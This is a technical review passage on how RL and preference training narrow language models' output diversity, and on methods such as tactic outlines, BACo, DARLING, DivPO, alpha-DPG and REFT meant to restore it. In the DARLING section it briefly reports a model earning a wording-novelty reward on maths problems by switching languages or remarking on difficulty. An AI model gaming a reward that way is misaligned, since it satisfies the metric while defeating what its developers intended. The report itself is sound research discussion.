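Lean is a programming language for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model trained with RL to write Lean proofs, on 244 theorems. The model proved 42 of them with 32 attempts per theorem, and the same number with 64. Burton then gave the model a fixed schedule of 15 outlines built from tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a Lean proof. With 16 attempts per theorem, the outlines added 12.3 theorems on average over three runs, a gain of 45%. The gain came from the content of the outlines rather than from variety in the prompt, since paraphrased prompts did no better than the original and irrelevant comments made the results worse.

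The outlines made the search much more efficient, but they may not have helped the model prove anything that ordinary sampling would have missed. If 12.3 theorems is a 45% gain, the model proved about 27 without outlines and about 40 with them, while ordinary sampling reached 42 with twice as many attempts. These figures don't quite support Burton's description of the result as breaking the plateau. Results from a newer model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, are better evidence of hidden proofs. With outlines, it proved three theorems that ordinary sampling never reached, although its total didn't rise.

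The study is weak evidence that RL caused the narrowing. Burton calls the effect specific to RL, but the base model proved nothing with or without outlines, so it had no variety of proofs for RL to reduce. Goedel-Prover, a model trained with SFT, proved ten fewer theorems on average with outlines, but it may differ from the DeepSeek models in many other ways. The outlines also supply part of the idea, like the opening steps that Zhou and Li gave their models on Countdown puzzles. The results show that a model can finish a proof it rarely starts, but they count theorems, so they don't measure how many different proofs the model has for each one.

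### Asking for another point of view

A prompt can ask a model for the opposing opinion. That stopped working on models that Dierking and colleagues had trained towards one side of a cultural divide. The problem extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. Under RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the problem worse.

Some checkpoints no longer picked the opposing option on a multiple-choice question but could still argue for it in free-form answers. Further training weakened that ability too.

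The final Llama 3.1 models were given extra training on recognising which answer expressed which view. After a small number of updates, their success at both recognising a view and adopting it on request rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. A few updates are unlikely to teach a model a set of values from scratch, so the models had probably kept that knowledge. Dierking and colleagues caution that the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that wording. The test also supplied both options, so it doesn't show whether the models could come up with a position themselves.

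They also propose controlling the mix of views during RLHF. The developer chooses a target share *q* for each view, and training penalises departures from it. If *p* is the share that RLHF alone would give a view, its share at the optimum is proportional to

$$p^{1-a}\,q^{a}$$

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. Suppose RLHF alone would give two views 99% and 1%, and the target is half each. With *a* = 0.5, they end up with about 91% and 9%.

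In preliminary tests, a practical version called stance-distribution matching moved the model's mix of views towards the target while the model also learned to favour the rewarded side of a different value. But the method pools answers to many prompts, so a model could meet the target overall and still take the same side every time it answers a particular question.

### Borrowing from the base model

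Wang and colleagues built BACo, a system in which a base model chooses some of the words and its post-trained version chooses the rest. In the best version, the post-trained model writes the next word if its own top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the word if it is uncertain, meaning that its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the post-trained model writes it if not. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the words and increases variety.

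The researchers compared methods by plotting diversity against quality at many settings and measuring the area under each curve. When diversity was measured by meaning, the average area was 0.360 for BACo, 0.247 for the best earlier method and 0.104 for the post-trained model at different temperatures. They also ran Llama 3.1 70B on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests. At matched quality, 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p, a rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one.

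Four expert human annotators judged BACo's content more diverse than the post-trained model's in 77% of comparisons on *NoveltyBench* and 58% on real chat prompts. They also rated BACo higher for quality, with averages of 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on *NoveltyBench* and 3.83 against 3.44 on the chat prompts.

The quality result is surprising because BACo takes words from a base model. An automatic scorer had rated the two sets of responses about equal, giving the post-trained model 5.93. In another of the team's tests, a post-trained model at its default settings scored 7.62. The prompts differed, but the lower score may mean that the raters saw the post-trained model at an unusually high temperature. That would make BACo look better than it would against an ordinary chatbot.

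Combining two post-trained models with the same rules brought almost no benefit, so the variety seems to come from the base model. BACo therefore shows that the base model has ideas worth using, but not that the post-trained model kept them. Averaging a model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint doesn't show this either, because the variety could come from the checkpoint. Users of commercial chatbots can rarely apply either method, because companies seldom offer the base model.

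### Rewarding different ideas

Developers can also change RL itself. DARLING, a method introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies each response's quality reward by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in content. A classifier trained on human judgments identifies which responses differ.

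Suppose a group contains eight equally good metaphors: six use a river, one a weaver and one a thief. Each river metaphor differs from only two of the other seven, so it keeps 2/7 of its reward, while the weaver and the thief keep all of theirs. The average reward becomes 0.46, which gives each river metaphor an advantage of −0.18 and the other two +0.54. Under ordinary GRPO, all eight would have an advantage of zero. Sinha and colleagues' reward rescaling follows a similar principle, but they used puzzles, for which a program could decide which answers were the same.

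Li and colleagues trained two Llama chatbots on 10,000 real chat prompts and counted their distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the chatbots' responses to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
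| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely responses | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The GRPO row is a direct before-and-after test of RL on open-ended requests. The smaller model lost about 60% of its distinct answers, and the larger one lost about 20%. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same algorithm and benchmark and saw almost no loss, so the effect must depend heavily on the model, the reward and the training settings.

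DARLING avoided the loss and improved quality on most tests. On difficult general prompts, its win rate was 31.1% compared with GRPO's 33.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DARLING also omits GRPO's step of dividing advantages by their standard deviation. When DARLING included that step, the 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing the step from ordinary GRPO raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28.

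One example suggests that the number of ideas did rise. Before training with DARLING, the 70B model answered Amazon four times when asked for one website to buy a leather wallet. Afterward, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. But the user had asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning, and every new answer came with a long justification. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. Some of the increase in the count may therefore come from more varied explanations of the same suggestion. The classifier that scored the models was trained on the same human annotations as the one that supplied the reward, so the two probably make similar mistakes.

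Rewarding varied wording worked less well. The researchers replaced the classifier with the share of four-word sequences in a response that appeared in no other response. Quality stayed about the same, but the 8B model gave 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49. On maths problems, the model learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

In a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING with a classifier for maths solutions scored 3.5 points higher than GRPO on the first attempt and 7.6 points higher with 128 attempts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. These gains are useful, but nobody counted how many methods the models used.

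### Preferring the unusual response

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, made a similar change to the pairs of responses used in DPO. DPO usually trains the model to prefer the highest-rated of several sampled responses to the lowest-rated one. Their method, DivPO, trains it to prefer the most unusual of the good responses to the least unusual of the poor ones. The developer decides how wide a range of scores counts as good or poor, and how to measure unusualness.

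In the first test, the researchers made 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. More than 10% of the people were called Astrid. The table shows unique values as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. Both kinds of training generated new pairs as they ran.

| Training | Unique values | Valid answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
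| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The paper's summary gives the gain over DPO as 45.6%, but that figure is in percentage points. DivPO's share was more than six times DPO's. The starting model's share is a little inflated because it comes from fewer than half as many valid answers, and a smaller set usually contains fewer repeats. Raising the temperature instead sharply reduced quality.

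Producing more first names is weak evidence of producing more ideas. In the second test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At one setting, the model trained with DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on the DivPO model's words contained 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's. The researchers didn't count plots, so the story results show only that the wording became more varied.

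Li and colleagues provide better evidence about ideas, because they also tested DivPO on *NoveltyBench*. The 8B model gave 4.34 distinct answers after DivPO, about twice as many as after GRPO but fewer than before training. Its win rate was 43.5% after DivPO and 48.7% after GRPO.

### Matching a filtered base model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), begin by specifying which mix of answers the model should give. Their target is the base model with its wrong answers removed:

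$$p(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,v(y)$$

Here *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RL with pass-or-fail rewards and a weak KL penalty has almost the same optimum.

Their algorithm, α-DPG, trains the model to reduce its divergence from this target. The parameter α determines how the algorithm measures that divergence. When α is near 1, the measure is close to the reverse KL, which penalizes the model only lightly for missing correct answers. When α is near 0, it is close to the forward KL, which penalizes wrong answers only lightly. In practice, the trained model doesn't match the target exactly, and α affects whether the remaining errors are mostly wrong answers or missing correct ones. If the match were exact, the divergence would be zero for every α, and the choice wouldn't matter.

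*Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* (2026), a post summarising the work, reports tests of the method on Lean theorems. With α set to 0.25, the method solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method tested. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched or beat standard RL on the first attempt and typically solved more theorems than standard RL within 256 attempts.

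GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy to prove, but after training, the model failed in 256 attempts to prove some hard ones that the base model had occasionally proved. With α at 0.25, the model lost almost none of the hard theorems, but fewer of the medium ones became easy. GRPO with a strong KL penalty gave a similar result, so developers can get much of this protection for hard theorems without a new algorithm.

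The researchers also measured the variety of tactics and of premises (the known results a proof relies on). Models with more variety tended to solve more theorems when given 256 attempts, but fewer on the first attempt. Tactics and premises are closer to ideas than wording is, although two proofs can use different tactics to carry out the same strategy. α-DPG also can't fix an imbalance in the base model, because its target preserves the base model's ratios between correct answers, so a proof that was rare before training would remain rare compared with the common ones.

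### Changing the first word

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) change only how responses begin during training. A maths solution usually opens with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never used some openings that worked nearly as well as its most likely one. On school maths problems, it gave the most likely opening an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely about 0.000013. Yet it solved 87.7% of the problems when forced to start with the most likely opening and 85.4% when forced to start with the twentieth.

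Raising the temperature can't fix this without making every later step less reliable. Even at a temperature of 2, a group of eight samples would include the twentieth-ranked opening only about 1.4% of the time. Kim and No's method, REFT, picks four openings at random from the model's top 20 and divides the training samples equally among them. The model then writes the rest of each solution normally.

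Samples that began with randomly chosen openings were more varied in meaning than ordinary ones, even when the researchers removed the first token before measuring. That test covered samples drawn for training. For the trained models, the researchers report only the number of problems solved, so the results don't show that the models ended up with more methods for each problem.

REFT generally improved accuracy. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, it raised average first-attempt accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.8%. Most of that gain comes from eight additional problems on three small exams, though Kim and No report that the improvements held over three training seeds. With 64 attempts, REFT added an average of 3.1 points across six combinations of model and algorithm. However, in 10 of the 12 comparisons with 64 attempts, models trained with ordinary RL already solved more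 problems than the starting model, so REFT had little lost coverage to restore.
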